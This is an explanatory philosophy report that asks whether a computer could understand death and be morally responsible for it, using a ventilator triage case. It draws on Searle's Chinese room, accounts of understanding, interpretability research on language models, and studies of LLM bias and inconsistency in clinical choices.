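# Could a computer understand life and death, and could it then be morally responsible?

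## The question and the notions it needs

This report's question combines one from the philosophy of mind, whether a computer could understand life and death, with one from ethics, whether it could be morally responsible for a death. The two are linked because people ordinarily excuse a being that had no idea what it was doing, so an answer about understanding tends to affect the answer about blame. Both questions have become practical because software now takes part in medical and military decisions.

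An imagined case brings these notions together. In an epidemic, a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A program reads both patients' records and ranks them. The staff connect the higher-ranked patient, and the other, a woman of sixty, dies that night. Her daughter asks why. The program writes four clear paragraphs about the state of her mother's lungs and kidneys, each patient's chance of survival and the aim of saving as many people as possible, ending with a sentence expressing sorrow for the family's loss. The medicine and the arithmetic are correct. This is the triage case, named after the medical term for sorting patients by how badly off they are so that limited resources save as many as possible.

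Under the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), a policy for hospitals that run short of intensive care, a triage team gives every eligible patient a score from 1 to 8, and the lowest scores have priority. Once someone has assessed the patients, a spreadsheet can rank them. The policy also keeps the triage team separate from the treating doctors, partly to spare those doctors moral distress. No one has reason to protect a spreadsheet from such distress, which raises the question of what would have to change about a program before someone did.

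Language models, the programs behind chatbots, already produce numerical rankings of this sort. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 pairs of invented patients and had it choose one of each pair and score both from 0 to 100. (The resources were things such as a specialist appointment or a rehabilitation grant; none of the scenarios involved a ventilator.) The chosen patient also had the higher score 95.1 percent of the time. But the choices still followed race and status, even though the instructions stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. Gandhi and Balas estimated that an Indigenous patient would be chosen over an otherwise identical white patient 80.7 percent of the time, and someone in a high-status job over an hourly worker only 30.5 percent of the time.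 Scores and choices can therefore agree while both depend on things that nobody asked the model to weigh. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, a review, places triage in the highest tier of risk, open only to research and pilots under formal oversight, so the triage case goes beyond what that framework allows.

Suppose a doctor on the triage team had reached the same ranking from the same records. What might she have understood that the ranking doesn't contain?

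### What there is to understand

The woman in the second bed used to breathe, talk and recognise her daughter. She now does none of this and never will again. Someone who grasps that much has the minimal concept of death, which means they expect a being to act as the living do and understand that it no longer does and never will again. A program could set a field to "deceased" and close the record with or without this concept, and the field would look the same.

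The doctor also knows that she herself will die. Personal mortality is the fact that one will die, and grasping it takes more than having the concept of death. A child could fully understand that the dog is never coming back without yet applying this to herself. A creature can also be mortal without knowing it, as is presumably true of a mosquito.

Understanding a death also involves understanding why it matters. In the chapter *Can Machines Be People?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow ties our concepts of life and death to a sense that each human life has a unique value, to grief as a fitting response to the dead, and to the possibility of remorse for what one has done. On his account, making sense of such talk also requires recognizing the difference between remorse and regret, or between a sincere claim and one made in jest, which includes being sensitive to tone of voice. This matters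 for the program's closing line of sorrow, because a doctor could write the same words either because they are in the form letter or because she means them.

A person can have the concept of death, know that she will die, and still not see why anyone else's death matters. A cold enough killer would be an example. Sparrow would probably resist fully separating these, since he thinks grief and remorse are part of what gives talk of a person's death its meaning. That disagreement is about how much the concept contains, and it is easier to state with separate names for the concept of death, an understanding of one's own mortality, and an understanding of why a death matters.

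### What "sufficiently capable" could mean

It is common to hear that a computer could understand all this if only it were capable enough. Capable in what way?

One reading is that the computer gets more power, meaning that the same program has faster chips, more memory or longer to run. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) provides a small example. In the study, twelve language models chose between two patients for one scarce treatment, where one patient had a history of, say, heavy drinking or smoking. The models rated such patients' responsibility for their behaviour at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the treatment to the patient without the history, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the same model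 does more computing before it answers. With the setting on, most model families attributed more responsibility, which brought them closer to the human answers, but their allocations moved, if anything, further toward random choice and so away from the human ones.

Another reading is better performance, such as fewer wrong rankings. This needs a standard, since it is a moral question whether deciding at random is worse than what most people chose. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, took theirs from training materials for medical staff: 87 patient descriptions, each with an official answer among four categories. Five of the six models they tried, all old by now, consistently beat guessing. Yet a prompt about utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do the most good overall, lowered the scores of three of them, even though that is close to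 the principle triage rests on. (Kirch and colleagues say plainly that the results don't support using the models for real triage.)

Because of oddities like this, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, separate performance, which is how a system does on a task, from competence, which is the underlying ability. High scores are evidence of competence, but further tests can overturn that evidence, because a system can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Low scores can also mislead when something unrelated to the ability causes them.

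"Capable enough" can also mean a different kind of system, perhaps one with a body it has to maintain, with wants of its own, or with an inner organisation unlike that of any present program. Someone can believe that more power would never give today's programs understanding and still think that some machine could have it.

### Symbols, thoughts and experience

Information processing is turning inputs into outputs by a procedure, whatever the symbols mean and whether or not they mean anything to the system. The barest picture of it is a machine table, a list of instructions that all have this form:

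$$(S_i, I_j) \rightarrow (S_k, O_l)$$

In state $S_i$, on input $I_j$, the machine moves to state $S_k$ and gives output $O_l$. Let $S_1$ be "ventilator free" and let the input be the scores 3 and 5. According to the table, the machine then moves to $S_2$, "ventilator taken", and gives the output "first bed". The words in quotation marks are labels for human readers, and with other labels the same table could assign a parking space. John Searle based his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese purely by following rules, on this gap between procedure and meaning.

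Intentionality is the property of being about something. It has no special tie to intending to do something. A thought about a dead friend is about someone who no longer exists. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in the 1870s, found this puzzling. Nobody can kiss a person who doesn't exist, but one can love Anna Karenina, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. Words and pictures are also about things, insofar as people use them to convey what they have in mind. So the sentence "she died at four" in the program's explanation is about the dead woman, at least for the daughter who reads it. That leaves open whether anything inside the program is about her.

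Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a given state. When a patient is short of breath, a bedside monitor detects falling blood oxygen and sounds an alarm, while the patient feels the panic of not getting enough air. A healthy medical student can learn every fact in the textbook about breathlessness and not yet know that feeling.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, so any material with the right organisation could have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives an admittedly simple example, in which pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity may play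 that part. A Martian or an android in which a silicon state played the same part would also be in pain. A functionalist can therefore think that a machine could fear death, and also that no machine yet built has a state with anything like the right causes and effects.

Much of the recent argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights, and it learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Millière and Buckner describe two stages in building a chatbot. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, often trillions of words. After "To be or not to", for instance, it should give "be" a high probability. Developers then train the network further on sample exchanges and on people's rankings of its answers, so that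 it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Condolences are common in what people write, and a considerate reply to the daughter would include one, so it is unsurprising that a model produces the line of sorrow. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring from the first stage of training that such a system only predicts tokens, since the way a network was trained doesn't settle what it learned.

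### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be morally assessed as its own. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. The woman who died was a patient in this sense as well as the medical one. People can wrong a newborn baby but don't blame it for crying, so it is a moral patient but not a moral agent. A healthy adult is both. Only moral agents can be morally responsible, which means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification. The daughter's "why?" is such a demand, and one question in the triage case is whether the program is the right party to address it to.

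In *The Turing triage test*, Sparrow imagined a machine in the patient's position. A hospital loses power, and an administrator can keep only one of two patients on life support. Sparrow then replaces one of the patients with an artificial intelligence that also needs the electricity to go on existing. If the administrator still faces the same kind of dilemma, Sparrow argues, machines have reached a moral standing comparable to a human being's. Sparrow uses "moral standing" to mean the power to oblige others to respect one's interests, so his test is for moral patients. It doesn't directly bear on whether a program that ranks people is a moral agent, and a machine might conceivably be a moral patient without being a moral agent, or the reverse.

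### Morality and mortality

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to declare moratoria on weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. "Machines lack morality and mortality," he wrote in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and as a result they should not have the power of life and death over humans. Heyns wrote the report for the UN Human Rights Council, where states debated it on 30 May. This was their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

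That sentence contains two claims about machines and an inference from them. Heyns develops only the claim about morality. He stresses that a robot's "autonomy" is nothing like free will or moral agency, and says that robots lack the compassion that decisions over life and death may require. He adds that because robots have no moral agency, they cannot bear responsibility for a death in any recognisable way.

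Heyns spends less time on why mortality should count. He comes closest in a passage on what holds people back from war, which lists their aversion to getting killed, to losing those they love and to having to kill. Only the first depends on being able to die, since an immortal could dread losing a friend or having to kill a stranger. The passage is also about the people who would send the robots, who risk less by sending them. Elsewhere he treats the wish to survive as a disadvantage of human soldiers. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot at once to save himself, while a robot could move closer and hold its fire until someone shot at it.

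Either claim could be true without the other. A god in a myth might be just and immortal, while a mosquito is mortal but has no morals. Heyns's conclusion also requires a further premise, that whoever decides over life and death must be a moral agent, or must be able to die, or both.

Heyns supposed for the sake of argument that the weapons could obey the laws of war and save lives on average. He still held that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence makes up for it. Better performance would therefore not answer his objection, though a different kind of system might. It is less clear how far his sentence applies in a hospital. He was writing about decisions to kill, and he noted that robots in surgery and rescue work make no such decision. The triage program ranks two people for one ventilator, and one of them will die whatever the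 ranking, so the program doesn't kill anyone in the way a weapon does.

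## How understanding differs from information processing

Nobody disputes that the triage program processes information when it takes in two patients' records and produces a ranking and a letter. But the doctor's brain also processes information when she reads the same records, so information processing alone can't be what distinguishes the program from her. The dispute is over whether some information processing is also understanding, and what makes it understanding.

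Philosophers mostly start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts depend on one another. A doctor who understands respiratory failure, for example, sees how the lungs, blood and kidneys affect each other. The philosopher James Woodward explains this as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a patient would have lived with a ventilator, or without one if her kidneys had been healthy. Few people object to this starting point, but philosophers disagree about what "seeing" consists of, and the disagreement matters most when the question is whether a machine understands.

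### Model, ability, history and experience

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) lay out the main options without defending any of them. They treat every claim about understanding as a claim that some system understands some target, and ask that both be specified. In the triage case, the target could be the scoring arithmetic, the course of the disease or what the death means to the daughter, and a program might understand only the arithmetic. The system could be the trained network alone, the network with access to a medical database, or the network and the triage team taken as one unit.

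On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation with the same structure as the thing understood. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, such as making predictions or solving new problems, whatever goes on inside. Suppose brain scans showed Newton's law of gravitation somewhere in a student's head, but he misapplied it in every exercise. Most teachers would say he didn't understand it, which is a problem for a purely model-based account. Ability-based accounts have trouble with a student who has seen the exam paper in advance, since he can answer the questions correctly without understanding them. Some philosophers combine the two accounts and require a model that the system can also use.

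Either account can also include a requirement about causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. They imagine a therapy program that has learned about a patient, Alex, by talking with her. A second Alex, whom the program has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the program in exactly the same internal state. It seems that the program understands the first Alex and not the second. If so, the difference must lie in how the program acquired its internal model and abilities, since these would be the same in both cases.

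The other possible addition is experience. Perhaps nobody fully understands breathlessness without having felt something like it.

### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues try out these accounts on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances for certain times (one second, two seconds and so on) and reads the answer off it. EQUATION uses a formula from Newton's physics:

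$$d = 0.5 \times g \times t^2$$

$t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, EQUATION gives $0.5 \times 9.8 \times 2^2 = 19.6$ metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so real objects fall somewhat less far than it predicts, while observed distances already include the effect of the air. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83 percent of the inputs and EQUATION on 76 percent. Which of them understands falling bodies better?

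On a model-based account, EQUATION is the program that understands, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, including that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP's entries may roughly fit the same pattern, but nothing in the program relates one entry to the next, so someone could change the entry for three seconds without affecting the rest.

EQUATION's formula is, strictly speaking, false of anything that falls through air, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to rest on true representations. Some point out that science is full of helpful falsehoods, such as frictionless planes. Others reply that the accurate part of such falsehoods is what helps. EQUATION seems to keep its advantage on both views, since the dependence on the square of the time is the accurate part of its formula.

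On an ability-based account, the answer depends on which ability counts. If understanding is just the score on this test, LOOK-UP wins by seven points. But researchers who test AI systems rarely care about a test only for its own sake. For a fall of 2.37 seconds, a time that isn't in the table, EQUATION gives about 27.5 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. So if understanding is the ability to deal with new cases, EQUATION wins here too. However, EQUATION would do well with a stone in a vacuum and badly with a feather in a garden, so it is unclear whether to credit it with understanding falling bodies in general or only compact ones that meet little air resistance.

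If understanding requires a certain causal history, whether either program understands depends on where its contents came from, which the example doesn't specify. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, the program is closely connected to particular objects that fell in particular places, and might have some understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. EQUATION's formula presumably came from physicists who also measured things, which would connect the program to falling bodies less directly but more broadly. If understanding requires experience, the programs don't differ, since presumably neither feels anything.

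A triage program could be built either way. One version might search old records for the most similar patient and report whether that patient lived, while another worked out how failing kidneys would affect the lungs. In a typical epidemic the first might even rank patients more accurately. (Ned Block took the idea of a table to its limit with a machine that holds whole conversations by looking up stored replies.)

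### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program, however good its answers. In later writings he set the argument out as premises, roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Form by itself does not suffice for content.

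If all three claims are true, running a program is not enough by itself for having a mind. The claim about programs is close to a definition, and the machine table illustrates it, since its labels could as easily have been about parking spaces. The claim about minds is just that they have intentionality. So the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that form isn't enough for content, which the Chinese room is meant to support.

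Suppose a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. He has a book of rules, in English, for which characters to write in reply, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers can't tell his replies from those of a native speaker. One slip asks what happened to the woman in the second bed. The man follows the rules and copies out characters that mean "she died at four". He doesn't know that anyone has died, or even that the question was about a person.

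Searle argues that the man in the Chinese room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either. People often take his conclusion to be broader than it is. He denied only that a program alone could produce understanding. He thought that brains are machines in a sense and that they do understand, and he allowed that something artificial with the brain's causal powers might understand too.

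### The replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the system as a whole understands Chinese even if he does not. Similarly, a person can understand English without anyone expecting a single brain cell to understand it. Chen and colleagues allow that understanding can belong to a distributed system without belonging to any one of its parts.

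Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. This answer assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would too. A defender of the systems reply can deny this and say that his brain now runs two systems, one that talks about its childhood in English but knows no Chinese, and another that answers in Chinese but knows nothing of that childhood. That would be very strange, but it could still be true. However, the systems reply only identifies where the understanding would be if there were any, and gives no reason to think that there is.

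A reason would probably have to come from what is in the rule book. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, agree with Searle that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, although they think that language models do understand language. They consider the rule book too primitive because it contains no model of how meanings relate to one another. But Searle also stipulated that the room's replies match a native speaker's, and a primitive book probably couldn't produce such replies. If only an enormously complex book could, imagining a man leafing through pages may be a poor way to judge what the system lacks.

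According to the robot reply, the Chinese room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the things its symbols are about. If the program were put in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for breathing would be causally connected to chests that rise and fall. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the reply adds a requirement of causal history.

Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, because the reply adds causal relations to the outside world. He also imagined the man inside the robot. The camera's signals reach the man as more symbols he can't read, and some of the symbols he writes out move the robot's arms without his knowing it. Searle concluded that the man still understands no more than before.

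Searle is right that the robot reply concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but this weakens the case for machines only a little. Someone can ask whether a hospital computer could understand death without claiming that its program alone would be enough, since the computer might also have sensors that monitor patients. Searle is less convincing when he puts the man inside the robot, because the reply was about the robot and he again looks for the understanding in the man. People also should not expect to notice a causal connection from the inside. The name "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon partly because a chain of speakers reaches back to him, and hardly anyone who uses the name knows the links in that chain.

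The same idea has led to an argument about language models that have no cameras at all. Some philosophers hold that such models can refer to strawberries because many of the people who wrote their training texts had seen and eaten strawberries. Critics say that this borrowed connection isn't enough, and that a speaker needs senses and a body of its own, or an intention to communicate. (The philosopher John Haugeland located the lack elsewhere, in the fact that computers don't care about anything.)

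The brain-simulator reply concerns a different sort of program, one that copies, cell by cell, the activity in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the slips and answers them. On this view, if she understands Chinese, the program should too, because it goes through all the same steps.

Searle replied by imagining that the man operates a vast system of water pipes, with a valve for every connection between the speaker's brain cells. He opens and closes valves as the rules direct until the right answer comes out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. For Searle, the pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce thought, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

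Functionalists will accept that the pipes have a mind if the organisation really is the same. They can add that the comparison with rain proves little, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation even though a simulated storm isn't wet, and the two sides disagree about which of these understanding resembles. Searle's case is also weakened by his never having identified the causal power that brain cells have and pipes lack, so nobody can check a machine for it. Still, functionalists haven't shown that organisation is enough for understanding. It is hard to believe that water in pipes could understand Chinese, although it would be about as hard to believe that brain tissue could if we didn't already know that it does.

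The room therefore supports the claim that form doesn't suffice for content less than Searle wanted. It shows that a man can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it doesn't follow that nothing in a system that runs a program could ever understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland mocked that inference with their luminous room, in which a man waves a magnet in the dark, sees no glow and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Searle still seems right that fluent answers are weak evidence of understanding when we know nothing about what produced them, though researchers now know a fair amount about what produces the answers of language models.

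### What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability measure and change the internal activity of neural networks to learn how they work. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025, revised 2026) draw on this work to argue that language models have internal organisation that deserves comparison with human understanding. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels according to what gets connected.

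Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature, meaning a pattern of activity, for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature became active when the bridge was mentioned in different languages, described indirectly or shown in pictures, and it was strongest only when the bridge itself was the subject.

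That alone would show only a correlation, so the researchers also fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model then brought every conversation back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature, whatever one calls it, therefore helped produce the model's answers.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks how those facts change. The best example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on written moves from the board game Othello. A single move in Othello can flip many discs to the other colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Almost all the moves the model produced were nevertheless legal, even in games that opened with the move C5. The researchers had left all such games, about a quarter of the possible ones,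 out of its training.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Simple probes for black and white discs failed, while more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. But a complicated probe might have worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes succeed almost perfectly if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". And when researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, it then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. That seems hard to explain unless the model kept some kind of internal board and used it.

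Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. They gave the network examples but not the rule. At first it memorised the examples, but after much more training it could also do sums it had never seen, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

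From its weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a / 113$, where $k$ sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then combines the two angles by a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The sine has a matching rule. Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. With $k = 1$, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would also score about 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably from the correct answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them. The network has gone from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION without being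 given the equation.

On a model-based account, these findings are direct evidence of understanding, because a feature, an internal board and a rule are the kinds of internal structure that understanding requires. On an ability-based account, the networks' performance on unseen Othello games and sums is stronger evidence, and the internal findings are a reason to expect success on further cases. Whether Othello-GPT's internal board is *about* Othello is a separate question of causal history, and the answer depends on what kind of contact with the game is necessary. Othello-GPT never had contact with a board, and Li and colleagues trained one version on random computer-generated games. These experiments provide no evidence about whether a network experiences anything.

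The findings from Othello and clock arithmetic may not generalise to places like a hospital, where the input doesn't contain everything relevant. Researchers also still disagree about whether the tool that found the bridge feature reliably finds a model's own features.

Beckmann and Queloz put most weight on another problem, which is that a language model runs many mechanisms of very uneven quality side by side. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model estimated the sum at around 92 and separately worked out that it must end in 5, and together these gave 95. Sometimes a cruder mechanism determines the answer. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic of simple arguments correctly, yet models are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sound absurd, because mechanisms that respond to the content override the circuit. So a model may contain a mechanism that amounts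 to understanding and still produce a given answer without using it. To know whether the triage program understood the woman's condition, we would need to know which mechanisms produced her ranking.

### Definitions without use

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) look for failures that such a mixture might produce. They begin by asking why a few exam questions can test a person's understanding of a concept that has endless applications. Their answer is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

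They call such a set of questions a keystone. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, a function that gives 1 for every valid use and 0 for every invalid one, and let $f$ be someone's actual interpretation. If a person has $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in the keystone, then $f = f^*$. A language model that gets the whole keystone right while $f \neq f^*$ has what they call potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages that Catherine the Great's minister is said to have built. An exam that tests whether people understand the concept is then not a valid test for the model.

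In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then had the models use the concepts they had defined correctly in three tasks: judging whether something was an example of the concept, producing an example under certain constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

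The models got 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks wrong. They also misjudged about 28 percent of the examples they were asked to judge. The reported failure rate for judging is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 stands for guessing, which would be wrong half the time. On production, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 percent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 percent. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

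A further test suggests that the models had no stable interpretation at all, as opposed to a consistent but mistaken one. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example (or a non-example) of a concept, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. Across nine models, the answers contradicted the original output about 11 percent of the time once one undoes the scaling. For GPT-4o it was about 32 percent and for o3-mini, a model that does extra reasoning before it answers, between 1 and 2 percent. (DeepSeek-R1 also reasons first, and it was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 but did worse on the editing task, with 52 percent wrong against 36.)

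The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* makes the fair complaint that the experiment has no human comparison. Plenty of students can recite a definition and then fail to apply it, so a correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, and they found that adding correct judgments to the test of understanding improved the results only modestly. But that doesn't tell us how often people fail. The post also halves all of the main failure rates to undo the scaling. Only the rates for judging examples were on the doubled scale, so this makes the models look better than they were. Its author still guesses that people wouldn't fail 20 to 30 percent of the time.

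On an ability-based account, these failures count directly against the models, at least if understanding a concept includes being able to use it. On a model-based account, they are indirect evidence. The failures would make sense if one mechanism produced definitions and another, worse one handled examples, roughly as Beckmann and Queloz's account of many uneven mechanisms would predict. The experiments provide no evidence about causal history or experience.

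The models Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and no retest on newer ones could be found as of October 2026. The closest work is *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), a study of a similar gap in three small models that anyone can download. The researchers asked the models what characters in short stories believe and what they will do as a result. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed packet of mouldy food, does she know about the mould, and will she pay for the packet?

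One model, Llama-3.1-8B, identified the character's state of mind 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing because each question had two options. When Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its accuracy in predicting behaviour rose to 63.2 percent, though they caution that this doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge. So a model can recognise a state of mind but fail to use it to predict behaviour, and a hint can remove part of that failure. The largest current models may or may not have the same gap.

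The most important result for the triage case is how good the models' definitions were. The program's letter to the daughter is an explanation, and a clear explanation usually convinces us that a doctor knows what she is doing. Explaining was also what the models did best, even when they couldn't apply what they had just explained.

### Does understanding need consciousness?

Even if a future program passed every test of use, and researchers found the right model inside it driving its answers, some people would still say that it understands nothing, because there is nobody there to understand. Searle is the best-known philosopher who holds this view. The mathematician Roger Penrose holds it too, arguing that, as people ordinarily use the words, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires some awareness. But people settled on that usage when everything that could hold a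 conversation was conscious.

A better argument starts with particular things to be understood, such as love or grief. The philosopher Stephen Turner describes a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The girl may use the word correctly, but she lacks the experience that goes with it. Grief seems similar. To understand the dead woman's daughter, one has to grasp what her loss is like for her, which seems to require having felt something like it or being able to imagine feeling it. A being without any experience could do neither, so it couldn't understand her grief, even if it could say many correct things about it.

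If this argument works, it works only for states that there is something it is like to be in. It gives no reason to think that understanding kidneys takes consciousness. Even understanding grief might not take it. Chen and colleagues point out that experience might be only the way people acquire an internal model of love, and that their understanding afterwards comes from the model. A widower who no longer feels much of anything can still understand a new widow, which fits this suggestion. It would then be an open question whether there is another way to acquire the model, for example from the letters and diaries of millions of bereaved people. The daughter hasn't read millions of letters, and it isn't obvious what would happen if she could, although her mother would presumably say that reading about love isn't enough.

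On the other side, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that people confuse meaning with the conscious experience of meaning. Their example is the mathematical concept of a group, which goes back to Évariste Galois. The concept had many consequences that neither he nor anyone else had yet thought of, and later mathematicians found them. The relations between the ideas were there before anybody experienced them. They argue that a system could therefore be sensitive to those relations and work with them without experiencing them, and that this would be genuine understanding.

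The example supports the claim that meaning can go beyond what anyone is conscious of, but that isn't enough for understanding. A group theory textbook also contains many relations that its readers haven't noticed, and it doesn't understand them. Understanding also requires a system that *uses* the relations, and on this point the network that does clock arithmetic is better evidence than Galois. Someone who thinks that grasping a thing has to feel like something will reply that the network uses the relations without grasping them. It is hard to see what further fact about the network could settle that disagreement. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable in people, who often have it about things they turn out not to understand.

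So whether understanding requires experience probably depends on the target. The case for requiring it is weak for the program's account of the woman's lungs and much stronger for the letter's last sentence, about sorrow. In the table, the target is the woman's illness and death, along with her daughter's loss where experience is relevant.

| Account | What the triage program would need | What would count as evidence | What would not be enough |
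|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | An internal model of how her organs, the treatment and her survival depend on one another, which actually drives the ranking | Researchers change the model's internal record of her kidney function, and her rank and the explanation change as they should | A correct ranking, which a stored table could also give |
| Ability-based | Reliable performance on unfamiliar patients and on questions about what would have happened otherwise | Tests on cases unlike the training data, including tests of whether the program can apply what it explains | A clear letter to the daughter |
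| Causal history, added to either | The right sort of connection to real patients, through monitors and records or perhaps through the writings of people who have watched someone die | Facts about where the program's data came from | Its scores or its internal state, since a different history could have produced the same ones |
| Experience, added to either | Having felt breathlessness or loss, or being able to imagine feeling them | No accepted measure of experience exists | A sentence expressing sorrow |

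## Whether more computing power could produce understanding

People who doubt that any present program understands death often expect a later one to understand it simply because it is bigger and faster. This relies on the claim that a large enough increase in quantity can produce a change in kind, which is true of some things and so worth testing. But adding computing power can mean two things. A hospital can run the same triage program on faster chips and get the same rankings sooner, or a developer can use the extra power for training, which changes the network's weights and so produces a different program. The best-known arguments against the claim are about running a program, while most of the recent evidence for it comes from training.

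### Turing's atomic pile

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the objection that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. On that view, someone puts an idea into the machine, and the machine responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile (an early name for a nuclear reactor) below critical size. A neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is big enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

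Suppose that each neutron sets free $k$ new ones on average. One incoming neutron then leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{for } k < 1$$

neutrons, counting itself. That is 10 if $k$ is 0.9 and 100 if $k$ is 0.99. Once $k$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit. A larger pile has a larger $k$ because fewer neutrons escape through its surface. So every neutron behaves as before, but somewhere in the growth of the pile $k$ passes 1 and the pile as a whole behaves quite differently.

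Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one leads on average to less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may answer an idea with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he didn't claim to have shown that it could. He called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

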